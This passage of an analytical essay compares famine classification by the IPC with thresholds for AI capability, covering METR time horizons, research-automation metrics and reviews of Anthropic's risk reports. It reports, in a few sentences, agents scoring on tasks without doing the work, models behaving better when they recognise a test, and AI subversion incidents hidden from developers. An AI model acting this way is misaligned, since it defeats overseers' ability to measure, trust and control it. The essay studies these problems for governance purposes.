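| 210 days | 25% | 32% | 40% |
| 1 year | 9% | 14% | 20% |
| 18 months | 2.7% | 5.3% | 9% |

Shortening the response time *T* helps more than refining the growth estimate. At *d* = 105, cutting *T* from 18 months to 210 days raises the trigger from 2.7% of the dangerous level to 25%. The higher trigger is also easier to defend, because a model at 2.7% of the dangerous level will look harmless to almost everyone who has to pay for the response.

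*T* also includes the wait for the next test. If a developer tests every 90 days, an indicator can pass the trigger the day after a test and go unnoticed for 89 days.

### When growth is not exponential

The rule sets the trigger too late if growth speeds up. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Someone who needed 210 days to respond and relied on the historical figure would have set the trigger at half the dangerous level. At the 2025 pace, the indicator would reach the dangerous level in 135 days, 75 days before the response was complete. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar speedup in a broader index of AI capability, where the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before.

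If automating AI research speeds up further automation, the doubling time could keep shrinking. In the model by Chan, Winter and colleagues of an AI research force that improves itself, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If an indicator behaved that way, starting with a doubling of 105 days, a 210-day response would need a trigger at 19% of the dangerous level instead of 25%. An 18-month response would come too late however high the dangerous level was, because the doubling times (105, 80, 61, 46 and so on) add up to only about 437 days. Real growth would hit some limit first, but that limit might not be below the dangerous level.

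If growth slows down, the trigger merely fires too early, and the developer pays for safeguards before it needs them.

Indicators can also jump, because AI capability reaches the public in separate releases. An indicator at 24% of the dangerous level would rise to 120% after one release that multiplies it by five, so a trigger at 25% would give no lead time. To get earlier warning, the developer would have to test during training or forecast the next model's score.

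Measurement errors can also delay a warning. If a reading is too low by a factor *k*, the formula gives a delay of *d* times the base-2 logarithm of *k*. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At *d* = 105 days, that would shift the warning by about four months.

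### METR's time horizons and the limits of its tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the measurement works. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks in its set, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks six times each. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent works, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person.

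The time horizon is attractive as a leading indicator because it is a number, has followed a trend for years, and moves before most real-world effects do. In 2026, however, the best models became too capable for the tasks used to measure it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, describes even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already succeed at most of it. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When an agent can do nearly everything in the set, too few hard tasks remain to estimate the point at which it starts to fail.

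Suppose the dangerous level is a horizon of 160 hours, about a working month, and *d* is 105 days. The formula then puts the trigger for a 210-day response at 40 hours, well beyond what METR could reliably measure in May. For an 18-month response, it puts the trigger at 4.3 hours, a level that models passed at some point between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 six months later.

Measurement takes time as well. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and it doesn't evaluate them all. Checking the results is also getting harder. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate because the agent had found a way to score without doing the work.

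METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The models were much weaker on the new tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. A trigger based only on tasks that a computer can mark could therefore fire long before AI can do the rest of a researcher's job.

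Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the error is already very large. He compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with internal OpenAI and Google figures for the length of real work their models can complete. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. By the formula, a factor of 33 corresponds to about 530 days at *d* = 105. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that real-world ability doubles more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. Anyone who sets a trigger on one scale and a dangerous level on the other could be wrong by well over a year. Both should be on the same scale, preferably the one closer to real work.

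### Measuring research automation directly

A developer can also measure how much of its research is done by AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics and recommends using them together, since none tracks automation perfectly. The metrics can be put in rough order from early to late, much like rainfall, prices and deaths in a famine.

Results on tests of AI's research skill change first. Chan and his co-authors treat these tests, and randomised trials that compare people working with and without AI, as leading indicators of whether AI could automate research. Changes in how a company works come next. These include changes in how researchers spend their time, how often they use AI for high-stakes decisions, which permissions AI systems hold, and how spending shifts from staff to computing. Like the coping behaviour of a hungry household,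 they show people adapting to something that is already happening. A company can collect several of these indicators from its ordinary records.

Signs that human oversight is failing appear closer to the harm. The paper defines the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. One metric is the number of AI-made errors that human reviewers missed, counted by rechecking finished work. A rise in both these errors and the use of AI for high-stakes decisions would be more worrying, according to the paper, than a rise in either alone.

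Incidents are a late indicator for AI, as deaths are for famine. The paper proposes counting AI subversion incidents, in which an AI system undermines its developers' control. Such an incident is much stronger evidence than a test score, and a developer needs the count to learn whether its earlier indicators predict anything. But the count may not rise gradually as famine deaths do, because a system that hides its actions adds nothing to the count until someone catches it. A low count can mean that little is going wrong or that few people are looking. Incidents therefore belong in the description of a severe level, where they can confirm that things have gone badly wrong, and any response that takes months needs an earlier trigger.

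Several of the leading measures are already becoming less reliable as AI improves. In METR's trials, experienced developers did some tasks with AI and some without, and models from early 2025 slowed them down. By February 2026 newer models seemed to speed them up, but METR judged that the method had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the trial missed part of AI's effect. AI systems also often recognise a test and behave better during it, whereas measuring rainfall does not change how much rain falls.

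Anthropic has started to publish figures of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data.

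One such investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows both the value and the limits of inside access. It draws on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

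Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubled pace of progress, which gave very little warning. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had told investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and argued that it already had. Anthropic said in its filing four days later that it had met the threshold. The pace of progress is a lagging measure because one has to watch progress for a while to know that it has sped up. Outside checks add more delay. METR did not publish its review of the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models until 5 November, and an indicator that doubles every 105 days more than doubles in that time.

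Lifland and his co-authors now think an AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive during 2027. If they are right, fewer than 14 months remained when they wrote, so it was already too late to start building any safeguard that takes 18 months.

### Training compute as a failing proxy

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, once looked like the ideal early indicator. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and counting operations is much easier than measuring what a model can do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations to define frontier models.

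In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than that, and many considerably less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the totals include the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may still have used more.

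Compute, like rainfall, is an input whose effect depends on how people use it, but AI developers keep learning to do more with less. Suppose that a law sets a fixed compute threshold, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a model trained with an eighth of the threshold amount can do what a model at the threshold could do when the law was written. The same threshold therefore corresponds to a higher level of capability each year. Lawmakers could lower it every year, but they would need to measure capability to know by how much.

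The same problem affects plans to slow AI development by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN argues that Anthropic's figures make these plans less likely to work, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train a dangerous model, if they aren't already.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training and is one step closer to capability than compute. Each developer would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects better methods as well as bigger computers. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models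 learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

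## Classifying on disputed or missing evidence

Indicators of the same danger often disagree, and war or secrecy can leave some missing, but someone must still decide which phase a district is in. The IPC uses a procedure called convergence of evidence to reach one classification from conflicting indicators. AI evaluation has no settled equivalent, though in 2026 outside reviewers began checking developers' judgements in a somewhat similar way.

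### How a working group reaches one phase

A working group usually has data on some of five food indicators, all from household surveys. The Food Consumption Score reflects how often a family ate each type of food in the past week, and the Household Dietary Diversity Score counts the types it ate in the past day. The Household Hunger Scale covers severe experiences, such as going a whole day and night without food. The reduced Coping Strategies Index covers everyday ways of stretching food, such as skipping meals. The Livelihood Coping Strategies indicator covers bigger steps, such as selling land.

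The group then works in roughly four steps.

1. Members score the reliability of each source. They consider how sound the method was and how recent the data are, so a new survey of a random sample scores higher than an old one.
2. They compare each indicator with the IPC's cut-offs, which gives the share of people that the indicator would place in each phase.
3. They set these results beside food prices, fighting, the state of the markets and natural hazards, and discuss which indicators might be misleading locally.
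4. They agree on the share of people in each phase, usually to the nearest 5%, and apply the 20% rule to get a phase for the area.

The third step needs judgement because the same answer can mean different things. Michelson, Baylis and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, give the example of wild foods, which well-fed families eat routinely in some places but families elsewhere eat only in distress. A family that has already sold everything may also look better on a coping indicator than one that is still selling.

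A single survey usually supplies all the food indicators for an area, so they all get the same reliability score. Analysts can use the score to identify an unreliable survey, but not to decide which of its indicators to believe.

Suppose five indicators from a survey put the share of a district's people in Phase 3 or worse at 35%, 30%, 25%, 20% and 10%, an average of 24%. Analysts who trust the lowest figure most might settle on 15%, which puts the district in Phase 2. Others who trust the two highest might settle on 30%, which puts it in Phase 3 and calls for urgent action. Both groups could defend their choice under the IPC's rules, which bar analysts from simply taking the average. The analysts hold their discussion in private, so a donor sees the result without the argument that led to it.

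### When the Famine Review Committee steps in

The Famine Review Committee provides a second check on Phase 5 (famine) classifications. It convenes when a working group proposes one, for now or for a coming period, or when the group's members can't agree on whether there is a famine. An IPC partner or the IPC's central staff can also ask for a review if they have evidence of famine.

The committee relies on surveys that others run. It checks how they collected the data, whether the people surveyed represent the area, and whether the indicators point the same way, then decides whether the proposed classification is plausible. It can also find that the evidence supports a lower phase, or is too weak to support any phase. Unlike a working group, it publishes its reasoning at length.

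The committee also decides whether the evidence for a famine is "solid", with adequate data on all three thresholds, or only "reasonable". Both grades are Phase 5 and call for the same response. The weaker grade used to be called "Famine Likely", which could suggest that people might not be starving, although the doubt was about how complete the measurements were.

### Whether working groups exaggerate

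Donors have long suspected that the IPC's population figures are too high. Michelson and her co-authors interviewed 21 people who worked on the IPC or used its findings, and this was the common worry. One donor pointed out that a working group has an incentive to put more people in Phase 3 because that attracts money. A former working-group member thought the phases were generally right but that the group probably overestimated the number of people. Nobody suggested that the IPC was too cautious about Phases 3 and 4.

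The IPC itself asked members of the research team for an evaluation in 2021, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*. The results, published in *Nature Food* in December 2025, cover nearly 10,000 assessments in 33 countries from 2017 to 2023. They indicate that the IPC instead underestimates how severe food insecurity is.

The first test checks whether districts cluster around the 20% line between Phase 2 and Phase 3. Across thousands of districts, the share of people in Phase 3 or worse should be smoothly distributed. If working groups inflate their figures to attract aid, too many districts will sit at or just above 20%, and if they understate them, too many will sit just below. Economists use the same method, called a bunching test, to find people who report incomes just under a tax threshold.

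Michelson and colleagues grouped 9,394 assessments into steps of five percentage points, fitted a smooth curve that ignored the steps near the line, and compared it with the actual counts. There were 46% more assessments than the curve predicted at 15%, but 3% fewer at 20%, 15% fewer at 25% and 19% fewer at 30%. Only the difference at 20% was too small to distinguish from chance. The shortfall above the line roughly equalled the excess below it, as one would expect if analysts had moved districts down.

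Rounding doesn't explain the pattern, because the team also found bunching in assessments that analysts had not rounded. Local knowledge doesn't explain it well either. Analysts may have good reasons to lower the figure for a particular district, but those reasons should not so often leave it just below the level that calls for urgent action.

The headline figures come from the second test, which used 1,849 of the assessments, from 15 countries in 2020–2022, for which the researchers had the survey indicators that the working groups had seen. Averaging those indicators put 293.1 million people in Phase 3 or worse, 66.2 million more than the official 226.9 million, so the official figures may have missed more than one in five of the people in those phases. The average was higher than the official figure in 14 of the 15 countries. Both totals count some people more than once, because several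 areas appear in more than one round, so they don't show how many people were hungry at any one time.

A third calculation used whichever indicator looked worst in each place and gave 488.2 million. The researchers treat this as an upper bound because the indicator that looks worst may be the one that doesn't suit the place.

Nobody can observe true hunger directly, so the second test shows only that the working groups' estimates were lower than an average of their own indicators. If the indicators tend to overstate hunger in some countries, the working groups may have been right to go lower. To check whether one faulty indicator was responsible for the gap, the team left out each in turn, and the gap remained. They also found a weak sign that analysts in Afghanistan, the only country with enough data for this check, had lowered their figures because they expected food aid.

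The bunching test is better evidence of excessive caution because it doesn't depend on the average being right, but it accounts for much less of the undercount. The researchers roughly estimate that bunching at the line explains about 4.3 million of the missing 66.2 million, or 6.5%. The rest depends on the average. The test also can't identify which districts belonged in Phase 3. The researchers write in their manuscript that 46% of locations in Phase 2 should probably be in Phase 3 or higher, but this doesn't follow from their result. If the 15% group is 46% larger than it should be, just under a third of its districts are surplus, and the group is only part of Phase 2.

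The most useful finding for other warning systems is that the further apart the indicators were, the further the working groups went below the average. The study found no sign of undercounting in Phase 4 and above, where the guidance is more straightforward. Baylis thinks that the groups worry about being accused of exaggeration, "so, when in doubt, they undercount". The study can't prove that motive, but donors' suspicion of exaggeration could plausibly contribute to undercounting. In 2023 the money available already fell short of hunger-related needs by 33% to 53%, depending on the estimate.

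### Gaza from 2024 to 2025

Analysts in Gaza faced missing as well as conflicting evidence. Surveyors could not move freely, much of the health system had stopped working, and nobody had a reliable count of deaths from hunger and disease. The Famine Review Committee made the first four findings below, and the IPC published the last.

| Date | Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Famine imminent in the two northern governorates, expected by May | Extreme food shortages in phone surveys; a steep rise in child malnutrition at screenings |
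| June 2024 | No evidence that famine was under way; a high risk remained | More food deliveries and nutrition services in the north since March |
| November 2024 | Strong likelihood that famine was imminent in parts of the north | A collapse in aid deliveries during renewed fighting |
| August 2025 | Famine in Gaza Governorate, with reasonable evidence | Food and malnutrition thresholds passed; death rate inferred |
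| December 2025 | No area in Famine; the whole territory in Phase 4 | New data collected after the October ceasefire |

FEWS NET and the committee disagreed about whether the north had passed all three famine thresholds in April 2024. FEWS NET judged it possible, if not likely. The committee did not accept this, partly because FEWS NET's estimate of the available food left out commercial deliveries and some supplies for bakeries. With those included, the north seemed to have much more food. Neither side had a reliable death rate, so they argued largely about how much food had come in, which is an early and indirect indicator of famine. FEWS NET issued another alert that December and soon withdrew it.

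By August 2025 the committee had stronger data on food and malnutrition, and de Zwarte and colleagues date its famine finding to 22 August. It had too little data to classify the neighbouring North Gaza governorate, where conditions were probably as bad or worse, so the famine classification left out the people whom surveyors could not reach.

Israel rejected the finding, and its foreign ministry accused the IPC of lowering the malnutrition threshold from 30% to 15% for this one report. The IPC correctly replied that it had not changed its standards, since its 2021 manual already contained both thresholds. The 30% threshold applies when surveyors weigh children and measure their height, and the 15% threshold when they measure only the upper arm with a tape, a quicker method that usually finds fewer malnourished children.

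The ministry's more serious objection was that the IPC had ignored the death rate. The famine threshold is two deaths per 10,000 people per day, or about 200 deaths a day in a governorate of about a million people. Gaza's health ministry had recorded fewer than 300 deaths from malnutrition in the whole war. The committee reasoned that the recording of deaths had broken down, and that many people weakened by hunger die of disease, often at home. This is plausible, and mass deaths do follow when food shortages and malnutrition reach such levels. But the committee was inferring far more deaths than had been recorded, and someone could accept the evidence on food and malnutrition and still reasonably doubt that deaths had reached the threshold.

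Israeli officials also argued that the IPC overlooked the aid entering Gaza and relied on sources linked to Hamas. In July 2026, the IPC reported that more than 1.2 million people had faced severe food insecurity. COGAT, the Israeli military body that handles civilian affairs in the Palestinian territories, responded by again citing aid deliveries and alleging flawed methods (Halabi 2026, *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?*). Truck counts measure how much food crosses the border, but not whether families can reach or afford it, so a good household survey is better evidence. Where surveys are poor, deliveries deserve more weight, and the committee gave them considerable weight in June 2024.

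In December 2025 the IPC published a new classification of Gaza for a later period, after a ceasefire. De Zwarte and her co-authors write that the famine declaration "was retracted", but a retraction would mean that the IPC no longer believed there had been a famine in August. Later reports are consistent with a new classification rather than a retraction. UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen*, which summarises the 2026 global report on food crises, still lists Gaza Governorate among the places where the IPC identified famine in 2025. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Two-thirds of Gaza May Face Acute Hunger by Year-end Despite Improvements* (2026) reports the IPC's explanation that child malnutrition fell after food supplies and nutrition services increased. In *Famine has ended in Gaza*, Metz and Shurafa (2026) report that the IPC also credited the reduction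 in fighting.

The improvement doesn't prove the August finding correct, since more food would have helped in Phase 4 too, but it isn't evidence against the finding either. Readers can easily mistake a lower phase for an admission of error, and an AI developer that relaxes a safeguard after new tests should expect the same. It would help to state which period each classification covers and whether the earlier one still stands.

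### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic also lacked evidence when it had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule the capability out. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff instead. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examines that evidence.

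The crucial question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 45% gave the same answer as someone who put it at zero, so even if everyone had answered "unlikely", the risk could still have been substantial.

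Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic asked them to clarify. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question that way, so the accurate count was 15 people below 50% and one without a direct answer. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so any errors in the other direction went uncorrected. The survey's title and wording also presented it as a way to rule the capability out.

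METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had reasoned that the risk was low if the model couldn't fully automate research. But even without full automation, progress might speed up enormously if AI took over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's report. A conclusion can be right even when the evidence offered for it is inadequate, so it's useful for a reviewer to judge the two separately. The Famine Review Committee does something similar when it finds that a famine is possible but the evidence is too weak to classify one.

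METR was less independent than the committee, however. Anthropic could veto publication of the May review, although it removed nothing. It had the same power over a review of a different risk, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. METR accepts no payment for such work, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* by Chan and Huamani (2026), but companies give it access to their models.

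METR's assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research in October had better terms. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. Over about 11 weeks, METR's team saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It did not ask to try the models itself.

The team's main estimate was that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, but the several kinds of evidence behind it did not fully agree. On a combined index of many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. In informal polls,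 staff said AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for computers to run them. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team's members did not all agree that the rate had doubled.

This is effectively convergence of evidence, but without agreed cut-offs or a shared scale of reliability. Readers also can't repeat the judgement because, as Cotra points out, the material Anthropic removed includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster. That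 is a real concern, since publishing them could hasten the danger the assessment is meant to measure. A panel of reviewers from several organisations, all with access to the same private data, could reduce dependence on one team's judgement without making the details public.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubled pace of progress. Brinsa recounts that in August the company told the public that the speed-up from AI was significant but still below that level. The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just under two, and METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

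A district at 19% hunger is in the same position, and one such case proves little because some districts really are at 19%. In their famine study, Michelson and her co-authors could detect a bias only because they had thousands of assessments to compare. AI developers have made too few judgements of this kind for anyone to test yet whether they bunch just below the threshold. A developer could at least publish its central estimate and range alongside the verdict, so that readers know when a model is only just below the threshold.

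### Who has to prove what

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. But it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It therefore applied the stronger safeguards of its third safety level, including filters against weapons advice and tighter protection of the model's weights. This is precautionary activation, in which a developer applies a safeguard because it can't rule out a danger.

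Famine classification reverses the burden of proof. Analysts must show that an area has passed the thresholds, and if they can't, the area stays in a lower phase or goes unclassified. Which rule is better depends on several premises that hold better in some cases than in others.

The case for precaution begins with the limits of the tests, because a low score is reassuring but a high one doesn't settle whether the danger is real. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a limitation that Anthropic lists in its August *Risk Report* (2026). Survey data do not have this problem in the same form. If testing can't settle the question in time, the developer needs a default, and waiting for proof means defaulting to no safeguard.

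The second premise is that a wrong "no" would do far more harm than a wrong "yes". This is convincing for weapons advice, because an unnecessary filter annoys some biologists and costs the developer money until someone adjusts it, while a missing one could contribute to a pandemic. The premise is less convincing if the response is to stop training new models, since a company could lose its position and useful research could be delayed. People disagree about whether the danger of an accelerating research loop justifies those losses, and precaution alone can't settle the question.

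Wrongly classifying a district as in famine can also lead to deaths. If agencies sent famine-level aid to every district without a death survey, they would have to take food from districts where surveyors had found people starving. This is a good reason for the IPC to require positive evidence for Phase 5, but a weaker reason to require as much for Phase 3, where early help is cheaper. An AI developer, by contrast, can put a filter on one model without removing it from another.

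A third premise is that when outsiders must prove a danger, whoever controls the evidence gains by limiting it. A government can keep survey teams away from a hungry district, and a developer can test its model lightly or keep the results private. If the developer must show that a capability is absent, poor testing leaves the safeguards in place, so the developer has a reason to test well. The IPC's "reasonable evidence" grade partly corrects this problem, because a missing death survey can't by itself block a famine classification. But the grade doesn't help a place like North Gaza, where nearly all the evidence was missing.

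The strongest objection to precaution is that nobody can prove that a model lacks a capability. As tests become too easy for new models, developers may be unable to rule out any dangerous capability in any of them. The safeguards would then apply to every new model, and the threshold would no longer distinguish between them. That may be acceptable for filters and security, which could become standard, but a promise to pause under certain conditions would become a permanent ban.

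The developer therefore needs to say in advance how small a chance counts as "ruled out". For its next staff survey, METR suggested adding an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people give any percentage. If the policy requires safeguards whenever the chance is above 1%, fifteen answers of "below 50%" can't show that the safeguards are unnecessary. If it requires them only when the capability is more likely than not, the same answers might be enough, provided the staff judge this well. METR doubts that they do, because software developers in its earlier trials misjudged how much AI was helping them.

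The burden of proof can also depend on how disruptive the response would be. For a safeguard that causes little disruption and that the developer can easily reverse, failure to rule out the danger is enough. For a response as disruptive as a pause, something closer to the famine committee's weaker grade seems fairer. That would require clear evidence from two independent sources, such as tests of the model and records of real research, along with expert judgement on whatever nobody can measure.

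## Who declares a phase, and why they hold back

After experts decide which phase the evidence supports, someone in authority still has to announce it. In famine work, those officials are usually not the analysts, and they often have reasons to stay silent. AI developers mostly do both the analysis and the announcing themselves.

### Who may declare a famine

The IPC and its committee classify a famine, and the government of the affected country and UN agencies then typically declare it together. Edwards (2023), in *Are slow famine declarations costing lives?*, reports that the UN could technically declare a famine without the government's backing, but that politicians have a lot of influence in practice. A famine can therefore go undeclared even after analysts have classified it.

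A declaration has political force because it draws attention and makes it embarrassing to refuse help. It does not legally oblige donors to pay or armies to let food through.

Jose Lopez, the IPC's global programme manager, told Edwards that up to 100 analysts may contribute to a classification over many rounds of debate, and that the IPC designed the process this way to avoid political interference. Arif Husain, the World Food Program's chief economist, thinks this process is too slow for wars, when surveyors may have only a few hours in a place. He wants criteria that analysts could apply within hours. A quicker method would give a government less time to obstruct the result, but it would rely on less evidence, which the government could dispute.

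### Reasons for silence and for alarm

A government that declares a famine admits that people are starving under its rule. It may also lose some control, since foreign agencies and journalists will want to travel freely, including to areas held by rebels. Edwards adds that some governments deny a famine in order to punish a separatist region.

In a war, officials may also fear prosecution. Deliberately starving civilians as a method of warfare is a war crime under the International Criminal Court's treaty. A famine classification would help prosecutors because it records where and when people starved, but they must also show intent. They can also bring the charge without a classification. In November 2024, nine months before the Famine Review Committee found famine in Gaza, the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav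 Gallant, on charges that included starvation.

A government that declares a famine also has to find money to respond, and donors come under pressure to do the same. Donors may therefore be as relieved as the government if nobody calls it a famine.

The opposite worry is that some institutions gain from raising the alarm. A government may exaggerate hunger to attract aid. UN agencies such as the FAO and the World Food Program help produce IPC classifications and also raise money to respond to them, so a higher phase can bring them more funds. But analysts also have reasons to be careful. Luca Russo, an FAO analyst who chaired the IPC's steering committee, told Edwards that the worst mistake would be to declare a famine where there was none, because people would not listen the next time. Vanessa Roy of FEWS NET pointed out that calling a crisis a famine takes resources away from other places.

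There is limited evidence on which motive has more influence. One study found that working groups' estimates of how many people were in Phase 3 or above tended to be lower than an average of the groups' own indicators, which is the opposite of what people who suspect aid agencies of exaggerating would expect. But the study covered ordinary assessments, and famine classifications are too rare to test the same way.

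### South Sudan in 2020

In 2020 armed groups attacked civilians in Pibor, a county in eastern South Sudan, and burned about 39,000 homes. The largest flood in the area's history followed. South Sudan's working group met from 26 October to 16 November but could not agree on how many people were in Phase 5 in Pibor and five other counties. On 17 November the group asked the IPC's central staff for a review, and two days later the reviewers referred Pibor to the Famine Review Committee.

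The working group had put all of Pibor County in Phase 4. The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Conclusions and Recommendations for Pibor County* (2020) divided the county instead. Surveyors had reached only four western subdistricts, which had about three-quarters of the population. A third of households there reported hunger at the Phase 5 level, and 23% met a stricter test that also required other indicators to be severe.

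The choice of area could have decided the result. If 23% of people in the west were in Phase 5 and nobody in the east was, the figure for the whole county would be about 17%, below the 20% that a famine classification requires. The committee had good reasons to treat the west separately, because people in the east lived differently and the floods and fighting had affected them differently. IPC rules also allowed a separate famine classification for any area with at least 10,000 people.

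The evidence on malnutrition was less direct. Health workers had measured children's upper arms during a vaccination campaign and found that 21.4% of the children were acutely malnourished. In earlier surveys in Pibor, weighing children and measuring their height had given rates about ten percentage points higher than arm measurements did, so the committee concluded that the rate had passed 30%. In one of those surveys the difference was only seven points, which would put the rate at 28.4%. Western Pibor would have passed the 15% threshold for arm measurements in the IPC's 2021 manual.

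Nobody had surveyed deaths, and the water was too high to count graves. Local officials had reported 50 deaths from hunger, but the committee could not convert that figure into a death rate. The committee found it plausible that deaths among young children had passed the threshold, and classified the west as "Famine Likely" until July 2021. It left the east unclassified but issued a risk-of-famine statement for two of the four subdistricts there.

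South Sudan's government did not endorse the finding, and no famine declaration followed. Russo later said that the label "Famine Likely" had confused people and that donors had been slow to respond. Still, the committee had got past a deadlock, because the working group's members could refer their dispute to people outside the country, and those people had enough data to reach a view.

### Ethiopia in 2021

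War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020. In June 2021, the IPC published an analysis that put 353,000 people in Tigray and neighbouring areas in Phase 5 and about 5.5 million in Phase 3 or worse. Ethiopia's government refused to endorse the analysis.

The analysis did not classify any area as being in famine. The 353,000 people were about 4% of the population the IPC analysed, and it did not find that a fifth of the people in any one area were in Phase 5. But Mark Lowcock, then the UN's humanitarian chief, said publicly that there was famine in Tigray. No classification supported his statement, so the government could reject it without having to answer a technical finding. According to Edwards, Lowcock also claimed that a formal declaration was obstructed while he was in office, but others dispute this.

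Ethiopia then expelled the IPC, so no further IPC analysis could show whether Tigray had passed the famine thresholds by September, and the government did not need to win the argument about June's figures.

### Sudan from 2024 to 2026

Sudan's government also tried to leave the system, but with less success. It had already disputed the committee's finding of famine in Zamzam camp. On 23 December 2024, it suspended its participation in the IPC, which it accused of publishing unreliable reports that undermined Sudan's sovereignty.

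The next day the committee published its new findings anyway. It had found famine in Zamzam, in two other camps in North Darfur and in parts of the Western Nuba Mountains. It expected famine to reach five more areas by May 2025, including El Fasher, the besieged capital of North Darfur. In November 2025 the committee confirmed famine in El Fasher and in Kadugli, a town in South Kordofan. In February 2026 the IPC warned that child malnutrition had passed the famine threshold in two more parts of North Darfur, Um Baru and Kernoi.

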